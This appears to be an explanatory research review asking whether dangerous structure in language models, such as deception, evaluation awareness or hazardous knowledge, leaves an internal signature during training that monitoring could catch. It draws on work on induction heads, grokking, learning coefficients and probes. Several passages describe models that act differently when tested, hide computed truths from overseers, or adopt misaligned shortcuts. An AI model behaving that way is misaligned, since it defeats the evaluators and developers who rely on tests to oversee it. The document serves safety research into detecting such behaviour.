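# Whether dangerous learned structure has an internal signature distinct from ordinary capability gains

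## What would count as an internal signature of danger?

Large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their abilities by training on data. Most of what they learn is useful or harmless, such as grammar, arithmetic or the ability to continue a pattern after a few examples. Some of it could be dangerous, such as an ability to deceive people, an awareness of being tested that helps a model escape oversight, or knowledge of how to make a weapon. An internal signature of danger would be a measurable property inside the network that is present when dangerous structure forms or exists, and absent when only harmless structure does. Developers could watch for such a signature during training and step in early. Without one, they can see that a network is learning something but must find out by other means what it is.

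### How structure forms in training

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, or neurons, along connections of different strengths. These strengths, the weights, make up most of the network's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training starts from random parameters and a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the loss is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word (more exactly the token, a word or a piece of one) that really came next in the text. An algorithm works out how the loss would change with each parameter and moves all of them a little way downhill:

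$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the full set of parameters at step $t$, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, and $\eta$ is the step size. The update rule is the same whether the training text is a cookbook or a manual on nerve agents. This is the simplest reason to expect dangerous and harmless structure to form in the same way, but it is hardly decisive, because the same rule can produce very different structures from different data.

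After training, a network's parameters stay fixed, but its activations, the numbers its units produce, vary with the input. The activations at any one layer form a long list, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, defines a feature as a geometric structure in this space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. It defines a circuit as a set of components or features, with the flow of information between them, that together contribute to a behaviour.

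Language models are trained in several stages, and danger can enter at more than one of them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends on whether an answer is correct, for example on a mathematics or programming task. A model can pick up facts about pathogens from its pretraining text, but according to Barez and colleagues, models learn to flatter users and exploit loopholes in the reward mainly in the later stages.

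During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, which let researchers trace how a change developed. Most work on the internals of networks has looked only at the last checkpoint. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, likens that approach to an autopsy and hopes that monitoring the training process will reveal the precursors of unsafe behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a science of training dynamics, says that if a model is on its way to memorising sensitive text, its developers could change the data before the memorisation becomes fixed.

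### Dangers and the skills they resemble

A model's danger depends partly on what it can do and partly on what it tends to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls these capabilities and propensities, and notes that they are sometimes hard to separate. The distinction matters here because a measure of growing skill would, at best, detect only capabilities.

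Deception, for example, requires a model to compute something close to the truth and then output something else because of the effect on the reader. A model that gives a false answer because it never learned the true one is only mistaken. The abilities involved in deception also have ordinary uses, since writing a novel with a liar in it or helping with a negotiation requires a model to represent false beliefs and what produces them. The danger would come from a particular way of combining these abilities, so that the model withholds from its overseers what it has computed. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that training might produce an ability to deceive without anyone intending it, and that its unplanned origin would also make it hard to detect.

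Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, together with the ability to act on that knowledge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats it as separate from strategic deception and divides it into self-knowledge, inference and action. Much of it is welcome, since an assistant should know that it is a language model and that its information has a cut-off date. Evaluation awareness, a model's representation or statement that it is being tested, is worrying when the model behaves better under test than in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected in testing.

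Of the kinds of dangerous learned structure, hazardous knowledge differs least from ordinary skill. How a toxin acts on the body is pharmacology, and there is no evident reason for a network to store it differently from how aspirin acts. The danger comes from the subject and the person asking. Hazardous knowledge is still a practical concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

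A signature of hazardous knowledge would have to track subject matter, but that would be a mistake for deception, because a model can discuss lying without lying.

### Five places to look

A transition is a comparatively fast change in a model's behaviour or internal structure during training. Dangerous structure might arrive in a sharper transition than harmless structure, or at a characteristic point in training. But how abrupt a change looks depends on what one measures. Barez and colleagues point out that a behaviour can appear suddenly while the mechanism beneath it develops slowly, and that a sharp overall change can be the sum of gradual changes in many parts.

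**Geometry.** A network's loss forms a landscape over its possible parameter settings, with the loss as the height. Two networks can have the same loss but sit in valleys of very different shape. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures that shape. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many parameter settings can compute the same function. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the LLC.

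In a model with one parameter $w$ and loss $w^2$, the settings with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum span a width of $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$ the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The $w^4$ loss tolerates ten times as much imprecision in $w$, and in that sense its solution is simpler. If a deceptive and an honest solution reached the same loss with different LLCs, that difference could be a geometric signature. The two networks could still differ if their LLCs were equal, because the LLC leaves out nearly everything about what a network computes.

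Dangerous structure might be identifiable by its location, if harmful behaviour depends on a set of weights that useful behaviour hardly uses. Developers could then monitor or remove those weights. But a location found at one checkpoint may be out of date at the next. Barez and colleagues report that in some networks, an algorithm persists while the components that implement it change.

A **direction** is a line in activation space along which a concept varies, and a probe is a simple classifier that reads it. A typical probe computes $\sigma(w^{\top}a + b)$ from the activations $a$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and treats the result as the probability that the concept is present. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples. A probe for evaluation awareness, for example, would be trained on activations from test prompts and from real requests. It might also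 learn superficial differences between them, such as test prompts being tidier.

A causal signature of deception would be a component whose removal stops the deception and leaves useful skills intact. Kendiukhov separates probing, which finds correlations, from interventions such as activation patching, because activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. In activation patching, for example, researchers store one component's activation while a model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, then insert it while the model processes a sentence about the Colosseum. If the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component helps determine the answer.

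A difference at one of these levels does not imply a difference at another. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured the gap between direction and causal role across training in six openly released Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. By training step 1,000, a probe could read the variable of interest almost perfectly at every size. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was at least 0.98 on test items, where guessing gives 0.5. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the answer with that of random pushes of the same size. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was no larger than chance would give. The push worked against the right answer in four early combinations and clearly helped in only one.

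The intervention was deliberately simple, one addition at one site, so a stronger one might have succeeded. The variables were also harmless, and a property that a probe can read so early may depend mostly on surface features of the text. Still, the result is evidence against inferring that a model acts on a property just because a probe can read it.

A trace found in a finished model may not have been visible while it formed. Feature directions drift during training, and a probe fitted at one checkpoint gets worse at another, so a direction for deception in the final model may be useless for reading the model halfway through. Many measures of a mechanism's growth also depend on first studying the completed mechanism, and Barez and colleagues found that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective in this way. Some structures also form during training and later disappear,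 so an inspection at the end would miss them.

### The hope of stopping in time

In July 2023, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* set out a research programme for watching structure form in neural networks during training. It followed a meeting between specialists in singular learning theory and people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. It proposed to understand a network one phase transition at a time. It argued that phase transitions were known to occur in training, that they should be easy to detect with general measures, and that similar ones might recur across networks, much as every mouse has the same organs.

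In singular learning theory, a phase transition is a sudden change in the kind of parameter setting that the data favour. The agenda's conjecture was that most of the abrupt changes in actual training runs were transitions in this sense. A commenter on the announcement of Timaeus, a research organisation that works on the agenda, asked people to say whether they meant this kind of transition or merely an S-shaped loss curve. An S-shaped curve is much weaker evidence, because it shows that performance changed quickly but not what happened inside the model.

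The agenda's modest aims were to detect when structure changes, locate the change in a subset of the weights, and work out how it fits with the rest of the network. That would tell evaluators when and where to look. The ambitious aim was to prevent dangerous capabilities such as deceptiveness from forming, or to "abort training when we detect these transitions". The authors thought a view of the internals would help with problems including deception and situational awareness.

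A detector of change is enough to tell evaluators where to look, and it does little harm if it also goes off when the model learns a harmless skill such as counting. But to decide whether to abort a costly training run, developers need to know that the change is dangerous, which requires either a signature of danger or a further test that reveals what the model has learned. How many false alarms they would face depends heavily on how rare dangerous changes are.

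The researchers also did not think that transitions would cover everything. Their working hypothesis was that enough structure forms this way to make transitions a useful unit of study, and they listed several ways the programme could fail. When a reader asked why dangerous capabilities should come in discrete jumps at all, they replied that they did not necessarily expect all of them to. They said that those that do are more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them, and so should be studied first. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it gives no reason to think that a dangerous jump looks different from a harmless one, and it leaves the gradual dangers to some other method.

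Timaeus has since described its goal more broadly, as explaining how patterns in the training data give rise to a model's behaviour, with the shape of the loss landscape as one of the links. Barez and colleagues found no published system that monitors a training run, intervenes and checks the result from end to end at scale, though they did find demonstrations of individual steps.

### Two hypotheses

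On one view, dangerous structure has a distinct signature at one or more of the five levels. In the strong version of this view, a single property marks every kind of danger, so an alarm could catch even a danger nobody had thought of. In a weaker version, each danger has its own mark, which researchers would have to learn from examples. The rival view is that dangerous structure forms in the same way as any other structure, and that both dangerous and harmless structure can be sudden or slow, simple or complex, concentrated or spread out. If so, a probe can still find a direction for deception, just as it can find one for French, but that direction doesn't mark danger as such. The probe will also respond to harmless relatives of deception, such as a villain's speech in a play.

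Much of the disagreement comes down to what researchers compare. If $S$ is some internal measurement, such as a jump in the LLC, what counts is the ratio

$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{dangerous structure forms})}{P(S \mid \text{only harmless structure forms})}$$

Observing a jump as a model becomes deceptive helps estimate the top of this fraction but not the bottom. If the jump occurs just as often when a model learns arithmetic, the ratio is 1 and the jump is not evidence of danger.

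A fair test would start two training runs from the same checkpoint, a design that Barez and colleagues call a forked run. One run gets data that instils the dangerous structure, and the other gets harmless data of the same amount, format and difficulty. Without this matching, the runs might differ only because one dataset was harder or less familiar. The results support a distinct signature if some measure separates the two runs, and still does so with other random seeds, models and harmless controls. The support is stronger if the researchers fixed the measure and its threshold in advance, and if the difference appears before the bad behaviour.

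The rival hypothesis gains support if harmless gains differ among themselves as much as they differ from dangerous ones, or if disabling the parts behind the harmful behaviour also damages useful skills. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the measure may be too crude to detect one. It counts for more when the same measure detects a known change in the same model.

The answer may well vary with the kind of danger and the level at which the model is examined. Hazardous knowledge could have a recognisable direction but ordinary timing, while deception could depend on an unusual causal arrangement of ordinary features. In every case, deciding whether a signature is distinct requires knowing how much the internal traces of harmless gains vary from one another.

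## What do harmless capability gains look like inside a network?

In-context learning is the harmless gain that researchers have followed most closely. It is a language model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the rest, and it lets a model pick up a format from a few worked examples in its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced much of this ability, at least in small models, to a mechanism simple enough to describe in full.

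### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each token, and every layer adds to the values in these lists. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A matching score between the tokens' activations determines where each head copies from.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". In an early layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token to the position after it, so the activations at "sat" record that "cat" came just before. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token, the second "cat", with these records. The best match is at "sat", so the head copies "sat" forward and makes it more probable as the next token. The same rule completes any repeated pair, even one made of random tokens, so the model has learned an algorithm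 rather than a list of common phrases. The mechanism normally takes two layers because the induction head relies on the previous-token head's output.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the gap between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this gap stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly moved. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically assigns the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which for the large models came 1 to 2% of the way through training. The loss curve also had a small bump in this window, where the loss briefly fell faster instead of continuing to level off. One-layer models showed none of these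 changes.

The gain also made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the model got much better at finishing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely form at the same time, the researchers altered the architecture to let a single head match on the preceding token. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the ability. For the largest models, the researchers knew only that the two changes coincided, based on about 15 checkpoints. They also acknowledged that the bump in the training loss might instead mark the point where layers begin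 to work together, which would make several mechanisms possible at once.

Later work on small models supports the view that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a network to 19 effective parameters and found that three of them, which together make up an induction head, drove the drop in loss. Training only those three produced much the same loss curve, with the drop slightly earlier. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer first learned to guess between the two labels in its prompt, then jumped to near-perfect accuracy as its induction heads formed. Even in this clean transition, the network dropped an earlier method, since first-layer heads that had contributed directly to the answer no longer did by the end of training.

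### Complexity can fall as well as rise

A change shows up in the loss curve only if it affects the average loss over a lot of text. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent $\lambda$ for how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameter settings shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. It can detect changes that barely affect the loss.

In a model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and loss $u^2+v^2$, the settings with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold, so the LLC, $\lambda$, is 1. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, a rise in $u$ can cancel a fall in $v$, and the low-loss settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The same reduction in $\epsilon$ shrinks the strip only tenfold, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Making the loss steeper doesn't change $\lambda$.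 With $100u^2+v^2$, the low-loss settings form an ellipse with a tenth of the disc's area, but it still shrinks a hundredfold. In simple cases like these, the LLC is half the number of directions that the data constrain.

Singular learning theory uses this number to work out which solutions the data favour. With $n$ training examples, it gives a solution with average loss $L$ a score of roughly

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

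and the lowest score wins. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 5 higher. The simpler solution wins until $0.01n$ exceeds $5\log n$, at about 4,170 examples, and then the more complicated one takes over. This is a phase transition in the theory's sense, and in this example complexity rises as loss falls. Applying it to training is partly an analogy, because a training run adds steps rather than independent examples.

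Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a network with millions of parameters. Researchers instead add random noise to a checkpoint's parameters, while pulling them towards low loss and back towards their starting point, and record how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means a low LLC. Few exact values exist to check these estimates against, because each kind of model generally needs its own mathematical analysis (Kurumadani, 2026, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*). Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, checked them on a simple linear network with a known answer. The estimates followed a curve of the right shape, but with coefficients about 13 to 14% too low. The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not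 at one.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They drew a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for what had changed in each stage. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. From then until step 6,500, it learned common longer phrases and began to use the position of each token. The heads that later formed the induction mechanism also began to connect in this stage, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

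The induction transition split into two parts. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, previous-token heads formed, and the LLC fell while the loss barely changed. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, induction heads formed, and the LLC rose while the loss fell. Only the second part fits the theory's standard example, and Hoogland and colleagues could not say exactly what had become simpler in the first part. The first four stages appeared again in all five training runs with different random seeds. The researchers found no significant change in the model during the fifth stage, so a stage in the LLC curve does not always come with an identifiable gain.

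They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear function from examples in its prompt. It acquired in-context learning in a single long stage, from step 1,000 to step 40,000, as the LLC rose. The LLC then fell steeply as many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs, but this simplification made it worse on unusually large ones. The same broad ability therefore developed with a different pattern of complexity in this model.

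### A sudden jump with a gradual cause

In arithmetic modulo 113, numbers wrap round after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

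By examining the weights, the researchers found that the network adds numbers by rotating them round a circle. It turns $a$ and $b$ into angles, combines the angles using trigonometric identities, and scores every candidate answer $c$ by

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

for several values of $k$. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. A single $k$ separates some candidates poorly: with $k=14$, an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network mainly used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Added up with equal weights, they give the right answer 5 points and the answer eight too high about 1.4. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

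Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track its growth by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies left in, and how much it relied on them for the training sums. Both measures improved continuously before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the answers, then built the rotation circuit alongside them, and finally lost the memorised part because the training procedure penalises large weights. Test accuracy jumped only in this last phase, when the general method was already in place, so someone watching only test accuracy would have dated the new ability too late. But a developer could not have built these measures in advance, because they depend on knowing the finished circuit.

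In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. The local learning coefficient (LLC), estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen sums jumped. They interpret this as a move from a complicated memorising solution to a simpler general one. The average curvature of the loss also peaked before the jump and then fell, but it rose again at the end while the LLC kept falling.

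The measured decline is better evidence for this reading than the paper's formulas. The formula for memorising assumes a frozen first layer and gives an LLC of at most $pK/2$, where $p$ is the modulus and $K$ is the network's width. The general formula for the late solution gives a larger value, $K(3p-1)/2$. The formulas would predict a decline only if the late solution used just a fraction of the network's width, which the paper allows for but does not establish.

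Whether grokking happens depends on the set-up. Of 500 networks that Lakkapragada trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the change in the theory's score only weakly predicted how long the jump took. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the possible sums, because with larger shares models generalise without the delay. A network can therefore learn the same skill suddenly or steadily, depending on how much data it gets. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier work had not explained why training finds the circular method, since a network's ability to represent a solution does not guarantee that training will reach it.

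Larger models can also combine several computations to do one task, rather than use a single simple circuit. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, adds numbers through parallel computations. Each computation alone leaves the answer ambiguous, but together they determine it.

### Features and circuits in billion-parameter models

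To follow features through training, researchers need to match the features at one checkpoint to those at another. A crosscoder does this by learning one shared dictionary of features for the activations of several checkpoints. A feature that is needed to reconstruct the activations at only one checkpoint is probably specific to that point in training.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "the keys are" to "the keys is", in three open models with about a billion parameters each. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. During that rise, the model seemed to learn agreement with irregular plurals by about 1 billion tokens, and agreement in sentences with a distracting clause only later. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled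 off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

The researchers also estimated how much the model's preference for the right word would change without each feature, and divided each feature's total effect among the checkpoints. For Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A detector for the word ending "-ists" had most of its effect at the first two checkpoints, while a detector for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last. A detector for the token "man" had about half its effect at the first checkpoint, 1% at the second and nearly half at the third. So even for one grammatical skill, features gain and lose importance at different times, and some do both. We can't tell from three checkpoints how fast any feature formed, because one that appears between 1 and 4 billion tokens may have taken the whole interval to form or only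 a small part of it.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) is the most detailed comparison of geometry with a known mechanism. Ji, Wang and Sun used all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-1B to study how it closes nested brackets. They first intervened on the network to identify a circuit of 26 of its 144 components. Removing the part of the activations that tracks open brackets cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random parts of the same size had almost no effect. Pythia-1B learned this skill gradually and only partly, reaching about 60% accuracy with four kinds of bracket.

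They then tested whether the geometry around a component changes when its causal effect does. One measure was how sharply the model's predictions respond to small shifts in the component's parameters. Changes in this sensitivity from one checkpoint to the next had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's causal effect, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced each component's own effect with that of the typical component. The measure mostly detected when the model as a whole was changing, and was much less useful for finding which components were changing.

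Ji and colleagues' count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to individual components. It tracked changes in causal effect fairly well for components outside the circuit (correlation 0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). They explain that a circuit component grows mainly by getting stronger along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't raise the count. So a useful mechanism can grow without much change in the LLC. At the last checkpoint, ranking components by estimated LLC gave much the same order as ranking them by causal effect (correlation 0.64), but the correlation was only 0.16 on natural text with brackets.

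The study covers one model and one artificial task. It also casts doubt on some earlier measurements at this scale. The standard method for estimating the LLC moved each weight by several times its usual size, which was far enough to change the model's predictions, so the estimate was no longer local.

### Does the metric make the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in capability come from how researchers score answers. They were discussing jumps between smaller and larger models, but the arithmetic also applies to training. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each with the same independent chance of being right, and counts as correct only if all ten are. The whole answer is correct 3% of the time when that chance is 0.7, 35% when it is 0.9, and 82% when it is 0.98. Steady progress on each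 token therefore looks like a jump in the final score. Nanda and colleagues similarly observe that language models' loss falls smoothly with size even where benchmark scores jump.

This objection is strong against any claim that rests on accuracy alone, including the rise in grammatical agreement in Pythia-1B. It is weaker against the induction transition, where the bump is in the loss itself. To check whether their choice of the 50th and 500th tokens had created the jump in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues measured how fast the loss falls along the whole text. The same change appeared. Before the transition, the loss largely stopped improving around token 50, and afterwards it kept improving well beyond that.

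Grokking doesn't fit either side of the dispute neatly. The loss on unseen sums changes sharply along with the accuracy, so the jump in performance is real and not the result of a strict scoring rule. But *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) also stresses that the components responsible form smoothly before the jump, which comes when the general method overtakes the memorised one. The jump would matter even if a smoother score showed gradual improvement, because someone who needs a ten-step procedure gets little use from a model that reliably manages nine steps.

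Measures of internal change are open to the same objection. Hoogland and colleagues note that their stage boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and whether time is measured on a logarithmic scale. In a second experiment on tiny networks, Lakkapragada found that the relation between the theory's score and the time between transitions changed sign depending on how transitions were detected. A developer who wants to compare the sharpness of dangerous and harmless gains would have to make these choices before looking at the results.

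### A wide range of ordinary behaviour

Harmless gains vary enough to rule out several simple alarms. The LLC falls during a jump in ability when a network learns to add, so such a fall is not by itself evidence that a model has switched to a hidden strategy. The heads of an induction circuit begin to connect before behaviour changes, so structure that forms early does not necessarily indicate concealment. Bracket matching in Pythia-1B develops gradually, so an alarm set to catch only sudden changes would miss it, and could also miss a dangerous skill that grew at the same pace.

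Some of the variation is between skills, but a good deal of it comes from the training set-up. More data can remove the delay in grokking, and a different task and architecture can turn the fall and rise of the LLC during in-context learning into a single long rise. Harmless gains probably vary more than these results show, because most of the detailed evidence comes from networks far smaller than current models and from skills that researchers chose because they were easy to study. A dangerous gain would stand out by its speed or geometry alone only if it fell outside the full range of harmless gains.

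## Can a general measure of change tell what has been learned?

The loss, the size of the gradient and the local learning coefficient (LLC) are content-blind measures. They show how much or how fast a network changes, but their definitions don't refer to what it learns. The variety of harmless gains is one reason to doubt that such measures could reveal a dangerous gain. There is also a mathematical reason, which more accurate measurement can't remove.

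### The renaming argument

Suppose a small transformer, starting from random parameters, learns a paint-mixing chart. Each line names two paints and their mixture, such as "blue, yellow, green". If every paint name is replaced with a suitable chemical and every mixture with a suitable poison, the same chart lists which chemicals combine into which poisons.

The words themselves never enter the network. Each token is an index number that selects a row in one table of parameters, which turns tokens into activations, and a row in another, which turns activations back into predictions. Take the network that learned about paints and reorder these rows to match the new names. The reordered network gives each poison exactly the probability that the original gave the corresponding colour. If $\pi$ stands for the renaming, $\theta$ for the original parameters, $x$ for the two ingredients and $y$ for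 the result, then

$$p_{\pi\theta}(\pi(y) \mid \pi(x)) = p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If the original gives "green" a probability of 0.9, its loss on that line is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$, and the reordered network has the same loss on the matching poison.

Measures of change are also the same for both networks. The reordered network's gradient has the same entries in a different order, so its length is the same, just as $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(0, 3, 4)$ both have length 5. The usual training algorithms treat every row alike, so the two networks remain reorderings of each other after each step. The LLC depends only on the volume of nearby low-loss settings, and reordering parameters leaves volumes unchanged.

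In practice, the second network would start from its own random parameters rather than a reordered copy. But standard initialization methods draw every row from the same distribution, so across many random seeds the two charts produce the same spread of readings. An alarm that ignores token identity therefore goes off equally often for paints and for poisons. This applies to transition sharpness and to any other content-blind measure, including future ones.

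### Where the argument stops

The argument rules out a guarantee that a general measure will detect dangerous structure, but such structure could still tend to give unusual readings. Training data rarely contain two texts that differ only in their words. Renaming every word in a weapons manual would mostly produce gibberish, not a cookbook. Real weapons manuals and cookbooks also differ in vocabulary and repetitiveness, and a measure that ignores content could pick up those differences. But it would probably give similar readings for a weapons manual and a chemistry textbook.

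The exact symmetry also requires a network trained from scratch. A pretrained model already associates different things with "yellow" and with the name of a toxin, so the two charts could change it by different amounts. That difference might only show that the model's training data covered one subject more than the other.

A better hope is that dangerous computations have a typical structure. A model that behaves well only when watched needs a way to detect oversight, two ways of behaving and a switch between them. This extra machinery might raise the LLC. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could instead lower it. The intended solution to a training task may be complicated, while a misaligned shortcut is simple and fits the examples almost as well. Because the theory's score, $nL + \lambda \log n$, penalises complexity, it could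 favour the shortcut for a while even though the shortcut's loss is higher. So it's unclear whether an unusually high or unusually low LLC should trigger an alarm.

Harmless behaviors can also depend on this kind of switch. A model that answers in French when someone writes to it in French also detects a condition and switches between two ways of responding. If detecting a test is no harder than detecting French, a measure that ignores content offers little basis for telling the two apart.

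Some evidence suggests that such measures can distinguish kinds of mechanism. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated a separate LLC for each attention head in a two-layer language model by varying only that head's weights. Heads with the same function had similar LLC curves over training. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, ended with lower values than heads that memorise common phrases, and heads that memorised more phrases had higher values. A measure like this might detect deception if deception always required a distinctive kind of computation. But it would have to distinguish deception from other computations of similar complexity, which is harder than distinguishing rule-following from memorisation.

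### Aiming a measure at a subject

Data-relative measures avoid the symmetry because a researcher chooses the text used to test the network. Only one of the two networks does well on the list of poisons with the real names. Wang and colleagues' refined LLC uses this idea. It measures the volume of low-loss settings while varying only a chosen set of weights, and it can use the loss on any chosen data.

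Suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and its loss is $u^2$ on stories and $v^2$ on computer code. If we vary only $v$, the refined LLC is 1/2 on code, the usual value for a loss of $v^2$, and 0 on stories, where changing $v$ has no effect. We can therefore use the refined LLC to identify $v$ as the code-related part of the model.

Wang and colleagues found that two induction heads in the two-layer language model had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Removing that head mostly damaged predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it had partly specialised in code. The researchers trust the ranking of LLC estimates more than their values.

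Susceptibilities measure something slightly different: how a part of the network would respond if the training data shifted a little towards a chosen kind of text. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced them with shifts towards code and legal text, and used them to separate known circuits in a small model. Researchers don't need to retrain the model to estimate them. They randomly perturb the weights of one component $C$ and compute

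$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\Delta L_C,\ \ell - L\right)$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in average loss, $\ell$ is the loss on one particular token and $L$ is the average loss. Suppose one perturbation raises the average loss by 0.1 and the token's loss by 0.5, while another changes neither. The covariance is then 0.01 and $\chi = -0.01$. The negative sign means that the component matters more for this token than for text in general.

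This approach does not always require labels in advance. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, and found 510 interpretable clusters. About half matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into features. A developer could use the same method and check the clusters for anything worrying, but this would work only if the text contained the dangerous pattern and someone recognised it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) also points out that the framework does not test whether a response is reproducible, because the estimates come from sampling around a checkpoint and not from continuing the training several times.

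*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) runs the method in reverse. It starts from a desired change in the network's structure and calculates which training data should get more weight. In a language model with 3 million parameters, Wang and Murfet changed the weight of tokens that complete a repeated pattern. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost failed to form. With four times the normal weight, they formed earlier, and a model often had three instead of the usual one or two.

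Their other experiment is closer to the problem of hidden misalignment. Networks had to judge whether brackets were correctly nested, but the training data left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify all the training data correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would make one solution more complex, as measured by the LLC, and added similar ones to the data. One set led all 100 retrained networks to count. Another raised the average accuracy on the omitted sequences, where only checking the nesting gives the right answer, from 31% to about 50%.

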